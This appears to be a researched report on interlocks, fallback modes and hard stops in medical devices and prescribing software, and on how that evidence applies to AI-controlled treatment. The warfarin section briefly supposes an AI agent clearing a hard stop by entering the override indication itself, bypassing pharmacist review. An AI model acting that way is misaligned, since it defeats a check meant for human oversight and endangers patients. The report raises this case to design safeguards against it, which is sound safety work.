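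The right response depends on the patient's glucose and on how long the response has lasted. If glucose is low and falling, the insulin pump should stop. If the sensor fails while glucose is normal, a fixed background rate is probably safer than stopping. Even a correct stop becomes dangerous if it lasts too long, so some pumps suspend insulin for at most two hours. Researchers have tested this design in a randomised trial.

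### Permission that runs out

The opioid pump in Mangharam and Pappas's design runs only while the supervising computer keeps renewing a short-lived permission, because a network can lose a stop command. The pump stops when the permission expires, whether the network failed, the supervisor crashed or someone unplugged a cable.

The slides note that designers must work out how long the pump can run without endangering the patient, but do not calculate it. The earlier timing model gives an answer. Let P be the length of each permission, D the interlock's total worst-case delay (13.8 seconds) and tcrit the time the patient's oxygen takes to fall from the alarm level to the critical level. In the worst case, oxygen crosses the alarm level just after the reading on which the supervisor bases its last permission, and then the network fails. The pump runs for the whole of P before it begins to stop,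 so the patient is safe only if:

P + D ≤ tcrit

P ≤ tcrit − D

With the levels from the earlier example, tcrit is 0.69/α, where α is the speed at which oxygen falls. If α is 0.02 per second, tcrit is about 35 seconds, and the longest safe permission is about 21 seconds. If α is 0.05, tcrit is barely longer than the delay, which leaves almost no time for a permission. A working stop command could be just fast enough to protect that patient, but a 20-second permission could not protect them. The pump should therefore accept both, so that a stop command takes effect at once when the network works and the permission expires when the network fails.

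Very short permissions cause false trips. Suppose the supervisor renews permission every 5 seconds and the network loses 1% of messages at random. If each permission lasts 6 seconds, a single lost message stops the pump, which would happen about 170 times a day. If each lasts 20 seconds, the pump stops only after three losses in a row, or about once every two months. Real losses tend to cluster, so these stops would be more frequent. Pausing morphine for a few seconds would do little harm, because the amount in the body changes slowly.

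The countdown on the supervisor's permission has to run in the pump, where a simple timer circuit could enforce it even if all the supervisor's software failed. This is one of the more practical uses of hardware for AI that controls a device directly. The timer would not help if the supervisor kept renewing permission based on a frozen oxygen reading, so each renewal should require a new reading. When permission expires, an insulin pump should switch to a preset background rate instead of stopping.

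### A fallback mode that injured patients

A fallback mode is a simpler operating mode that keeps treatment going after a fault. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have one called Safety Mode. Its problems did not involve AI, but an AI-controlled device would also need a fallback mode, and its designers could make similar mistakes.

A pacemaker senses the heart's own beats and sends an electrical pulse when one is missing. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traces the problem to the batteries of about 13% of the family, all built before September 2018. Some workers' methods of processing a battery component had left higher concentrations of lithium salts, which could raise the battery's internal resistance as it ran down. The voltage in these batteries can drop when the pacemaker suddenly needs more power, usually for radio communication with a clinic's equipment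 or a home monitor (telemetry). If the voltage falls too low, the pacemaker resets, and three resets within 48 hours trigger Safety Mode. According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, the device can't leave this mode, so surgeons have to replace it.

In Safety Mode, the pacemaker works at a fixed 72.5 beats a minute, and clinicians cannot change its settings. It still withholds a pulse whenever it senses a heartbeat, but it uses a unipolar circuit, which runs between the tip of the wire in the heart and the pacemaker's metal case. This wide circuit also picks up signals from the chest muscles. Because the mode responds to signals as small as 0.25 millivolts, it can mistake muscle activity for a heartbeat and withhold a pulse the patient needs. A patient whose heart barely beats by itself may then faint or die. Boston Scientific warns that asking patients to tense their muscles does not reliably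 show who is at risk.

Some of these settings make sense for an unknown fault, such as unipolar pacing, which needs only one working conductor in the wire. But they were badly suited to a failing battery. Safety Mode delivers strong pulses that drain the battery faster, so the remaining charge may not last the three months doctors normally have to arrange a replacement. Replacing the device is also risky, because lifting the case out of the chest breaks the circuit and stops the pacing.

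By December 2024, Boston Scientific had confirmed 697 malfunctions among about 203,000 affected devices. At nine years, the rate ranged from 0.4% to 2.0% depending on the model, compared with about 0.1% for the rest of the device family. About 70% of Safety Mode events happened while clinic staff were communicating with the device. The company knew of two deaths, both in patients who depended on their pacemakers and were away from a clinic when Safety Mode began.

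*Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues, 2025) compared Safety Mode with the backup modes of three other manufacturers, using reports to the FDA from 2021 to 2024. Of 574 major adverse events, 525 involved Safety Mode. Patients fainted in 349 of the Safety Mode reports, and 204 of these described withheld pacing. None of the fainting reports for the other modes described it. The researchers think the high sensitivity probably caused most of the harm.

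These reports do not give the risk each time a device enters its backup mode, because the battery fault may have sent far more Boston Scientific devices into theirs. The counts also depend on how researchers select reports. An abstract with the same title by Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025) covered a longer period, 2014 to 2024, but counted 6 deaths across all the modes studied, compared with 13 in the other analysis. The difference in withheld pacing is the better evidence that Safety Mode's design was at fault, since more battery failures would not explain it.

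In August 2025, Boston Scientific released a software update, Brady SMR5, that tests the battery's resistance and disables wireless telemetry if it is too high. For patients with the update, the company no longer recommended replacing the pacemaker as a precaution. The update was in effect a new interlock. According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, it failed to block some wireless communication, and a magnet near the device could make it misread the test and disable telemetry unnecessarily.

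A second update, Brady SMR6, corrected these errors in March 2026, but a battery warning may still be too sensitive, which could lead doctors to remove pacemakers too early. Communication through a wand held over the chest can also still trigger Safety Mode in the clinic for some patients who depend on their pacemakers and are not monitored by the company's remote system. Boston Scientific is developing another update.

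According to the FDA, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries "associated with this issue" as of 18 March 2026. The FDA does not state that Safety Mode caused each of them. Its notice also covers early replacement and the errors in the first update, without dividing the total between these problems. Many of the injuries may be replacement operations, because Boston Scientific described early replacement as the most common outcome and US reporting rules can count an injury as serious if it requires surgery. An earlier FDA notice listed two deaths and 832 injuries, but for a smaller group of devices.

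Designers of AI-controlled devices should therefore test a fallback mode on simulations of the patients who would depend on it most, using the faults most likely to trigger it. Letting clinicians adjust the fallback settings for each patient in advance would also help, but Safety Mode does not allow this.

### Alarms, overrides and restarting

Patients may not know that their pacemaker has entered Safety Mode. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), only a clinic visit or remote monitoring can reveal it. The software correction made Safety Mode harder to detect in some patients, because disabling wireless telemetry also ends remote monitoring. With the second update, the monitoring system lists these patients as "not monitored" only after 14 days.

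The FDA's closed-loop guidance recommends that a device notify the user when it enters a fallback mode, giving the reason and how to resolve the problem. If a sensor comes loose, for example, a pump might continue at a preset rate while alerting the nurse and displaying recent vital signs and the amount of drug already given. For the design of fallback modes, the guidance refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's requirement that the display convey the system's "current state, mode, and intent" in a way that matches the operator's understanding.

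A closed-loop device can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If a ventilator keeps raising the oxygen supply as a patient's lungs fail, blood oxygen may stay normal, so the bedside alarm may not sound. The FDA therefore recommends alerting users when a device approaches its limits, for instance when it has run at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target.

Marks and colleagues describe automation as moving the clinician from "in the loop", making each change, to "on the loop", setting limits and watching for alerts. The clinician is still responsible but interacts with the device less often. The FDA warns that clinicians in this role may lose track of the patient's condition and, over time, become less skilled. A clinician who takes over after a trip may therefore need more help than one who has been adjusting the treatment all day.

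The FDA also recommends that a fallback mode never impede a user from safely taking over. A limit can meet this recommendation without an override button. For example, if a morphine pump has a fixed mechanical ceiling, a nurse can still inject the drug by hand when a patient needs more. But the interlock does not cover that injection, so a ceiling that is too low could push staff towards a less protected method.

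Restarting needs its own checks. If a nurse injected 4 milligrams of morphine while the pump was stopped, and the pump resumed without counting that dose, its limit would no longer cap the patient's total dose. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave before it returns to automatic mode. It is also sensible to require a person to investigate after repeated trips. The Therac-25 let operators continue after a malfunction by pressing one key, and they became used to doing so.

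An automatic restart is reasonable after a brief network failure but could be dangerous after a real drop in oxygen, because the pump might stop until the patient recovers and then cause the same overdose again. The FDA recommends logging every mode change and clinician intervention, which would help a hospital detect this pattern.

### The EU's stop requirement

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or override its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Both requirements apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

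Article 14 does not require the stop to be automatic or hardware-enforced, and it does not define a safe state. The morphine adviser could stop by no longer displaying recommendations. For an AI-controlled insulin pump, a button that cut off all insulin would probably not meet the requirement unless something else restored a background rate in time.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly.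 Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, confirms that those devices remain in that group.

That may change before 2028. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to adopt specific rules for them later. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate medical device law and asked the Commission for rules adapted to AI devices. The proposal is not yet law, but if it passes in time, medical device manufacturers may never have to meet the stop requirement in its present form.

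## Do interlocks on treatment devices reduce harm?

### Insulin pumps that stop when glucose is low

The strongest evidence that an interlock can protect patients comes from insulin pumps that suspend delivery for up to two hours when glucose is low. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports ASPIRE In-Home, a randomised trial of one such pump in 247 people with type 1 diabetes who wore continuous glucose sensors. For three months, 121 of them used a pump that stopped delivering insulin when the sensor read 70 mg/dL or less, without waiting for the user to confirm. The other 126 used a similar pump without this feature. The first group had to keep the feature on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., but it was optional during the day.

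The researchers counted a night-time low when sensor glucose stayed at 65 mg/dL or less for more than 20 minutes and the user did nothing to the pump. They scored each low by its area under the curve, which combines how far glucose fell and how long it stayed down. The average area was 980 mg/dL × minutes with the automatic stop, equivalent to 10 mg/dL below the 65 line for 98 minutes. This was 37.5% smaller than the control group's average of 1,568. Lows were also 31.8% less frequent, at 1.5 per person per week compared with 2.2. Multiplying frequency by area suggests that total exposure to low glucose at night was about 57% lower.

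The automatic stop did not, on average, replace low glucose with high glucose, which is a risk if a pump stops too often. The change in glycated haemoglobin, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, differed by only 0.05 percentage points between the two groups. Nobody developed ketoacidosis. The group with the automatic stop had three episodes of very high glucose with raised ketones and the control group had none, but the researchers attributed these episodes to faults in the infusion set (the tubing and needle that carry the insulin).

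The effect on severe lows is much less certain. The trial defined these as lows that caused a coma or seizure or required medical help. Four people in the control group had one, and nobody in the group with the stop did. If the stop had no effect, all four events would fall in the control group about 7% of the time. The group with the stop had no events in about 30 patient-years, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.10 per patient-year, not far below the control group's 0.13. A trial would need about 65 events to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a halving of severe lows, which at these rates means following about 2,700 people for three months.

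It is also unclear how many of the four events the stop could have prevented. In one, the lowest sensor reading was 76 mg/dL, so a pump set to stop at 70 would not have stopped. Two others began at 6 p.m. and 9 p.m., when using the feature was optional.

The pumps stopped about twice a day on average. More than half of these stops lasted less than five minutes, presumably because the user responded. About a fifth of the night-time stops lasted the full two hours. When these ended, glucose was still below 70 mg/dL in 33.1% of cases because insulin already in the body keeps working. Two hours after the pump restarted, the share below 70 had dropped to 3.9%, but 26% of readings were above 200. Because of the insulin still in the body, *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a UK guideline, advises staff not to rely on suspending the pump to treat a low. The patient needs sugar,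 since stopping the pump only keeps the low from getting worse.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which pump they had, and this could have changed how they ate or managed their diabetes, although both groups used similar amounts of insulin and tested their blood about equally often. Medtronic, which makes the pumps, funded the trial, employed three of the authors and helped collect and analyse the data. The researchers measured lows with the same type of sensor that triggered the stops, and did not check them against blood tests. These sensors typically differed from blood readings by 13.6%, or about 10 mg/dL at the glucose level that triggered a stop.

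The trial enrolled only people who had at least two night-time lows during a two-week run-in period, so people who rarely have lows would probably benefit less. It also excluded anyone with more than one severe low in the previous six months, who might have benefited most. Software triggers the stop, so the result supports automatic stopping but does not show whether hardware should enforce it.

### Stopping before glucose gets low

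Later pumps predict low glucose and stop insulin delivery before it happens. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested such a pump in 103 people aged 6 to 72. Each participant spent three weeks with the predictive stop and three weeks without it, in random order, and wore a sensor throughout. This design isolates the effect of the interlock well because each person serves as their own control.

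Participants spent an average of 3.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the stop and 4.5% without it, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The pump suspended insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day, about five minutes for every minute of low glucose it prevented. Average glucose was the same in both periods, so the extra stopping did little harm. Stopping this often would be unsafe with a treatment that patients cannot safely go without for a few minutes. The only severe low occurred without the stop, but one event is again too few to show an effect on severe harm.

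Unnecessary stops had a clearer downside in a 42-night trial. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review, describes the trial's system, in which a bedside laptop predicted low glucose and signalled the pump to suspend insulin. Among participants older than 14, glucose fell below 60 mg/dL on 21% of nights with the system and 33% without it. However, they woke with glucose above 180 mg/dL on 27% of mornings with the system and 21% without it. In children aged 11 to 14, the figures for high morning glucose were 42% and 32%. Morning ketones did not rise significantly, so the higher glucose was probably an acceptable trade-off for fewer lows at night.

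The largest reduction in severe lows came from the SMILE trial. Bosi, Choudhary and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy and safety of suspend-before-low insulin pump technology in hypoglycaemia-prone adults*, followed 153 adults at high risk of severe lows for six months. The group with a predictive stop had three severe lows, and the control group had 18. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the control group also tested their own blood instead of using a continuous sensor, so they lacked a sensor's warnings as well as the stop.

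Sensors may reduce severe lows even without an automatic stop. Medicine Matters, a medical news site, reports an analysis of 32,117 young people with type 1 diabetes. Those with continuous sensors had 6.74 severe lows per 100 patient-years, compared with 8.84 for those who tested their own blood. This 24% reduction is far smaller than the 83% in SMILE, so the automatic stop probably helped there too. But the analysis was not a randomised trial, and high-risk adults might gain more from a sensor than young people in general, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the stop's share of the benefit.

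Overall, there is good evidence that these stops reduce low glucose. Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues (2023), in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, found 11 studies of automatic suspension, ten of them randomised, with 1,130 participants in total. Manufacturers funded five of the studies.

### What happens when software also raises the dose

In newer hybrid closed-loop insulin systems, software raises and lowers the background insulin according to sensor readings, instead of only stopping it. The user still enters doses for meals. These systems are closer to AI-driven devices because their software can cause an overdose as well as prevent one.

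In *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues (2025) compared 7,088 young people using these systems with 6,834 whose pumps and sensors left the adjustments to the user. The table gives events per 100 patient-years.

| Outcome | Software adjusts insulin | User adjusts insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Severe low glucose | 5.59 | 6.63 |
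| Coma from low glucose | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 |

The difference in severe lows could be due to chance, but the differences in comas and ketoacidosis are statistically significant. If the software caused both, 1,000 young people using it for a year would have about three fewer comas and eight more cases of ketoacidosis. They would also spend 64% of the time in the target glucose range instead of 52%.

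The study was not randomised, so the software may not have caused the excess ketoacidosis. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but doctors may have given the automated systems to patients who were already struggling in ways the records did not capture. The excess was largest in young people whose average glucose was high, with 5.25 cases per 100 patient-years on the automated systems and 1.53 without them.

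Randomised trials are too small to show whether interlocks reduce harm. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials with 901 participants. Automated systems clearly improved glucose control, but the estimated effect on severe low blood glucose ranged from a 37% reduction to more than a fourfold increase. There were seven cases of ketoacidosis with the automated systems and one without. The analysis reports a 2.24-fold increase with a 95% confidence interval of 1.13 to 4.42, which is much narrower than eight cases would normally allow. *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children*, a review of trials in children under seven, had even fewer events and could not rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

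The likely causes of the ketoacidosis show a limit of interlocks that only stop a drug. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports that the trials consistently attributed these cases to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed, not to the software's decisions. If a tube comes loose, the software can order more insulin, but none of it reaches the patient, and a low-glucose stop cannot help. Protection would require a way to detect the missing insulin, such as the ketone checks that Karges and colleagues recommend, according to the German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025).

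### Opioid pumps that pause when oxygen falls

Researchers have tested a pump similar to the oxygen-monitored morphine pump in the earlier sections, but only in a small study. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* (Sng, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports its use in 19 women after gynaecological surgery at a hospital in Singapore. The pump delivered 1 milligram of morphine when the patient pressed a button, with at least seven minutes between doses at first.

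The pump averaged the patient's oxygen and heart-rate readings over 15-second periods and paused if either average crossed a safety limit. If the readings recovered, it allowed doses again with a longer wait between them. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm. It also paused if no reading arrived for a whole period, which is a fail-safe response to a loose sensor. Critically abnormal readings triggered an emergency stop, and a doctor or nurse then had to review the patient before restarting the pump.

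The pump paused for 14 of the 19 patients and made an emergency stop for ten. No patient had a clinically significant breathing problem. Either the interlock prevented serious harm or many of its stops were unnecessary, and without a control group the study cannot show which. Oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for more than a minute in two patients, so at least some of the stops probably responded to a real fall. Sng and colleagues acknowledge that interference with the sensor signals could cause false alerts.

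The patients' oxygen saturation was below 95% for a median of 1.9% of the time. Sng and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which patients spent about 65% of the first night after surgery below that level, and suggest that the pump may explain the difference. This comparison is weak evidence because the two studies involved different patients. Sng and colleagues also excluded people with sleep apnoea or serious lung disease, who are at greater risk from opioids. With only 19 patients, finding no serious breathing problems is compatible with a true risk as high as 15%.

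Supplemental oxygen could make this kind of interlock less effective, because it can keep a patient's blood oxygen normal while their breathing slows, so the pump might pause late. Sng and colleagues plan to measure breathing rate as well. Ocay, Otis and colleagues (2018), in *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents*, propose a pump that monitors both oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, which shows more directly whether the patient is breathing enough, but they give no results. They also warn that oxygen can fall even when the breathing rate is not low, so neither oxygen nor breathing rate is sufficient alone.

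Ordinary patient-controlled pumps already have a simpler interlock, the minimum time between doses. Ocay and colleagues point out that this is commonly six minutes, although opioids reach their peak effect after 7 to 15 minutes, so a patient can receive a second dose before feeling the full effect of the first. In the studies they cite, changing the interval had little or no effect on pain relief or side effects, even though this timing suggests that a longer interval would be safer. Perhaps most patients do not press the button often enough for the interval to matter, or the studies were too small to detect rare harm.

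Small studies are a general problem in this field. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (Califano, Caldonazzo and colleagues, 2026), a review of opioid pumps in intensive care, notes that combined analyses from other hospital settings could not assess dangerously slow breathing because most of the studies recorded no cases. Ocay and colleagues put its frequency at 2.3% of patients using these pumps. A trial would need about 4,000 patients, more than 200 times as many as Sng and colleagues studied, to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction by half.

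### Infusion pumps with programmed dose limits

A dose limit acts earlier than an oxygen monitor because it checks the setting before the patient receives any of the drug. Rothschild and colleagues (2005) tested such limits in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients*, which covered 744 admissions for heart surgery. They compared the same type of pump with its alerts and limits active in some periods and silent in others.

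The limits did not measurably reduce serious medication errors. There were 2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days with the alerts on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff bypassed the drug library, and with it the limits, for about a quarter of infusions, and they also overrode alerts. Rothschild and colleagues concluded that poor compliance probably contributed to the result.

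Bypassing probably doesn't fully explain the trial's result. If dose limits could prevent 28% of intravenous medication errors, the higher of the two estimates given earlier, and staff bypassed the limits a quarter of the time, the pumps should still have prevented about 21% of errors. The result fits better with the much lower estimate by Husch and colleagues, one error in 51.

A hardware limit that staff could not bypass would have applied to the remaining quarter of infusions, but it would still have missed errors within the permitted range. It might also have blocked unusual doses that patients needed. The Helsinki tests of newborn infusions showed that limits reliably catch tenfold errors, so such limits may still prevent rare disasters that a trial of 744 admissions would probably not include.

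More recent evidence suggests that errors with opioid pumps are rare. Ocay and colleagues describe an analysis of 82,698 patients in which 0.19% experienced a pump-related error, usually because someone had programmed the pump wrongly. About 63% of those patients had an adverse outcome, ranging from nausea or poor pain relief to slowed breathing. Even a perfect safeguard against programming errors would have helped only about 1 patient in 800. Ocay and colleagues recommend pumps with barcode scanning, but they also call for studies of whether new technology reduces programming errors and injuries in practice.

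### Emergency switches on radiotherapy machines

Trials of physical interlocks are much harder to justify, because no hospital could ethically remove the emergency switches from half of its radiotherapy machines to see whether more patients were injured. The evidence therefore comes from surveys and accident records.

Brezovich and Popple (2014), in *Patient safety considerations concerning the scheduling of emergency‐off system tests*, surveyed medical physicists about the emergency-off systems on their machines. These systems cut all power when someone presses a switch, so unlike an automatic interlock, they depend on a person noticing the danger. How they perform once the switch is pressed still shows how well a physical shutdown works. The 97 responses covered 4,110 accelerator-years (the number of machines multiplied by the years in use).

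| Event | Number reported |
|---|---|
| The system protected a patient | 33 |
| The system failed a routine test | 21 |
| The system failed when a patient needed it | 1 |

According to these reports, the switches worked in 33 of the 34 cases (97%) in which a patient needed them. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%. Counting the 33 cases as successes also relies on the respondents' judgement that the patient was in danger and that the normal controls would not have stopped the machine in time. The survey gives no details of what would have happened without the switches.

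The one failure killed a patient in the 1970s on a cobalt machine, an older type that uses a radioactive source. A relay that controlled the machine's movement had welded shut. The emergency switch stopped the machine, but when someone released the switch, the machine started moving again and crushed the patient's chest. Modern accelerators are much less likely to restart in this way because the operator must reset the switch, then the main circuit breaker, and then restart the machine. The shutdown is also fail-safe, because the breaker trips if the emergency circuit loses power.

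Brezovich and Popple also calculated how often a patient would be in danger if the normal controls and the emergency system failed independently. Let T be the time between tests and M the average time between failures of the emergency system. A failure happens, on average, halfway between two tests, so the fraction of the time that the system is broken without anyone knowing is approximately:

T / (2M)

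The survey implies that the emergency system fails about once every 187 accelerator-years and is needed about once every 121. If the system were tested every three months, it would have an undetected failure about 0.07% of the time. A patient would need it during one of those periods only about once in 180,000 accelerator-years. But the survey recorded a fatal failure in 4,110 accelerator-years.

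One event could be bad luck, but the formula doesn't account for how this patient died. It assumes that a switch either works or fails completely, whereas this one worked until someone released it. It might have passed a routine test that only checked whether the machine stopped. The formula is useful for deciding how often to test a switch, but it can seriously underestimate the total risk.

The survey has other weaknesses. It relied on volunteers from an email list and on their memories, which may reach back decades. Physicists who had seen an accident might have been more likely to respond, and those whose hospitals had been sued less likely. One anonymous respondent claimed 600 accelerator-years without an event, about 15% of the survey's total. Brezovich and Popple could not verify this, so they also calculated the results without it, which shortened the average time between failures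 from 187 to 160 years.

### Why falling accident counts are hard to interpret

Anaesthesia machines have several physical interlocks, such as the linkage between vaporisers. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery Equipment* (Mehta, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2013) found that the share of US anaesthesia malpractice claims involving problems with gas delivery equipment fell over several decades, to 1% in the 2000s.

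Interlocks may have helped reduce the percentage of claims that involved equipment, but hospitals made other changes in the same period. They introduced pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors, which can alert staff to a gas problem from any cause, and changed how they trained staff and checked equipment. The percentage could also have fallen because other types of claim increased. Claims data do not include how many anaesthetics hospitals gave, how many injured patients never sued, or how often an interlock prevented an injury. Of the 40 equipment claims from 1990 to 2011, 34 involved an error by staff, with or without an equipment failure, so mistakes were still possible even with good interlocks.

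Comparisons of the same patients before and after a change can be just as misleading. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of Loop, an open-source automated insulin system, for six months without a control group. Participants reported 181 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years in the three months before the study and 18.7 during it. Some of this drop may be a real benefit, but people may be more likely to try a new system after a bad few months, and many would have improved anyway. Participants also had to recall the earlier episodes but reported later ones in weekly surveys, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

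Unusually bad results tend to be followed by more normal ones, which is called regression to the mean. *Predicting Factors Associated with Hypoglycemia Reduction with Automated Predictive Insulin Suspension* (Habteab, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020) found this in the control group of the SMILE trial. The group's average number of lows did not change, but participants who started with many lows had fewer later, and those who started with few had more. A study that enrolled only participants who started with many lows and had no control group would have found an improvement without any new treatment. In SMILE, the group with the automatic stop improved by more than regression to the mean could explain, but the researchers needed the control group to show this.

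Accident counts can also miss the harm that a good interlock prevents. On the Therac-20, a dangerous software error caused the protective circuits to blow a fuse, and nobody recorded it as a prevented overdose. To measure an interlock's effect, researchers need a comparison in which other conditions stay the same. One way is to switch the interlock on and off, as Rothschild and colleagues did. Where a hospital could not safely switch an interlock off, a group of hospitals could introduce a new one at different, randomly chosen times. Records of how often it tripped, and what staff found each time, would help explain the results.

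### How closely the evidence applies to AI

The table ranks the evidence from the strongest study design to the weakest. The last column describes how similar each device is to one in which an AI system controls the treatment.

| Evidence | Design | Similarity to an AI-driven device |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin stops (Bergenstal and colleagues; Forlenza and colleagues) | Randomised trials in which everyone had a sensor | High: the device detects danger and acts without a person |
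| Insulin stop with a sensor (Bosi and colleagues) | Randomised trial, but the control group had no continuous sensor | High, for the same reason |
| Infusion dose limits (Rothschild and colleagues) | Controlled trial with alternating periods | Medium: the limits check a proposed setting, but a person enters it and can bypass them |
| Automated insulin systems (Karges and colleagues) | Large comparison without randomisation | Highest: software chooses the dose, but the study tests the whole system and not an interlock |
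| Opioid pump with automatic pause (Sng and colleagues) | 19 patients and no control group | High: the pump responds to the patient's condition |
| Emergency-off switches (Brezovich and Popple) | Survey based on memory | Low: a person must press the switch |
| Anaesthesia claims (Mehta and colleagues) | Trend in malpractice claims | Low: the interlocks prevent mistakes by people |

The best trials all tested interlocks triggered by software, while the evidence on physical interlocks comes from surveys and claims. Physical interlocks are harder to test and often guard against rarer accidents, so this difference in evidence doesn't mean that software interlocks work better. No study here compares a hardware-enforced interlock with a software version of the same safeguard. The case for hardware still depends on engineering arguments and on accidents such as those with the Therac-25.

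An AI system that controlled an insulin pump could use the same kind of stop that Bergenstal and colleagues tested, but the size of the benefit could be very different. If the AI gave large overdoses, a two-hour suspension might not prevent the resulting falls in glucose, because the insulin would already be in the body. The stop would prevent little harm if the AI rarely made mistakes. The AI might also respond to the high glucose that often follows a stop by giving too much insulin again, so manufacturers would need to test the controller and the stop together.

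The results are even harder to apply to an AI system that only gives advice. In the insulin trials, the interlock controlled the pump directly, without anyone's approval. A doctor can ignore an AI system's warning or place the order another way, much as staff in the infusion-pump trial bypassed the drug library.

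## Do hard stops and automated checks on clinical decisions reduce harm?

Hard stops and alerts often change what clinicians order, but few studies have measured whether they reduce harm to patients. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary prescribing software. It is closer to AI decision support than the device trials are in one respect, because the software affects the patient only through a clinician, who may ignore it. Since 2025, two studies in Kenya have tested an AI system that checks clinicians' decisions during the patient's visit.

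### A near-hard stop on warfarin and an antibiotic

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a hard stop on prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause severe bleeding. PharmMesh's developers accidentally deleted their check for the same combination. Ordinary warnings often fail to prevent such orders. Clinicians ignore many of them, especially those that seem clinically unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

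The trial began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006 and included 1,981 clinicians, mostly resident physicians (doctors still in training). Half received the new alert. If they ordered both drugs together, or one for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared saying that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past the alert by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weakened immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. Strom called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because of these two options. For the other half, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

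The hard stop greatly changed prescribing. It fired on 194 separate occasions, and in 111 of them (57%) the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 cases (14%) in the control group. In the other 83 cases, clinicians reordered the drug despite the hard stop, and in 78 of these the drug was warfarin.

But four patients in the hard-stop group received urgently needed drugs late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The People's Pharmacy, a health column, reports that some patients waited up to three days. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says none of the four came to harm. Because of these delays, the university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, about three weeks early. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop was so sure to work that giving the control group only a pharmacist's call would be unethical.

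The trial's main measure could not have revealed the delays because it counted any order that a clinician abandoned as the desired response, even if the order was for an urgently needed antibiotic.

Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, though with so few events the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 5%. To judge whether the hard stop's benefit outweighed these delays, a hospital would need to know how many bleeds it prevented, but the trial measured orders rather than bleeding. Compared with the pharmacist's call, the hard stop led clinicians to drop about 85 more orders. It would have prevented one or two serious bleeds if 2% of those drug combinations would have caused one, and eight or nine if 10% would have. These percentages are illustrative, and the trial was too small to reliably detect the difference between them.

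This hard stop would fire the same way on an order suggested by an AI system, because it checks the order, not its source. But a doctor who trusted the AI's advice might try harder to get past the block, while one who already doubted it might drop the order sooner. An AI agent with permission to enter orders could also record the pneumonia indication itself and clear the block without anyone phoning the pharmacist. A hospital that used such an agent would need to let only people override the block.

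### Orders improve more often than patients' health

Powers and colleagues at Yale University (2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Process measures, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test, improved in 88% of the studies that reported them, and outcomes improved in 79%. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a news account that transposes those two percentages, many of the outcomes concerned the delivery of care, such as the cost of duplicate laboratory tests. Only half of the studies that measured patients' health found an improvement, such as fewer blood clots in trauma patients or fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

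Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let a clinician continue after giving a reason. Hard stops worked better in three of them and made no difference in the fourth. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm, so they leave open whether hard stops protect patients better than soft stops, even in software.

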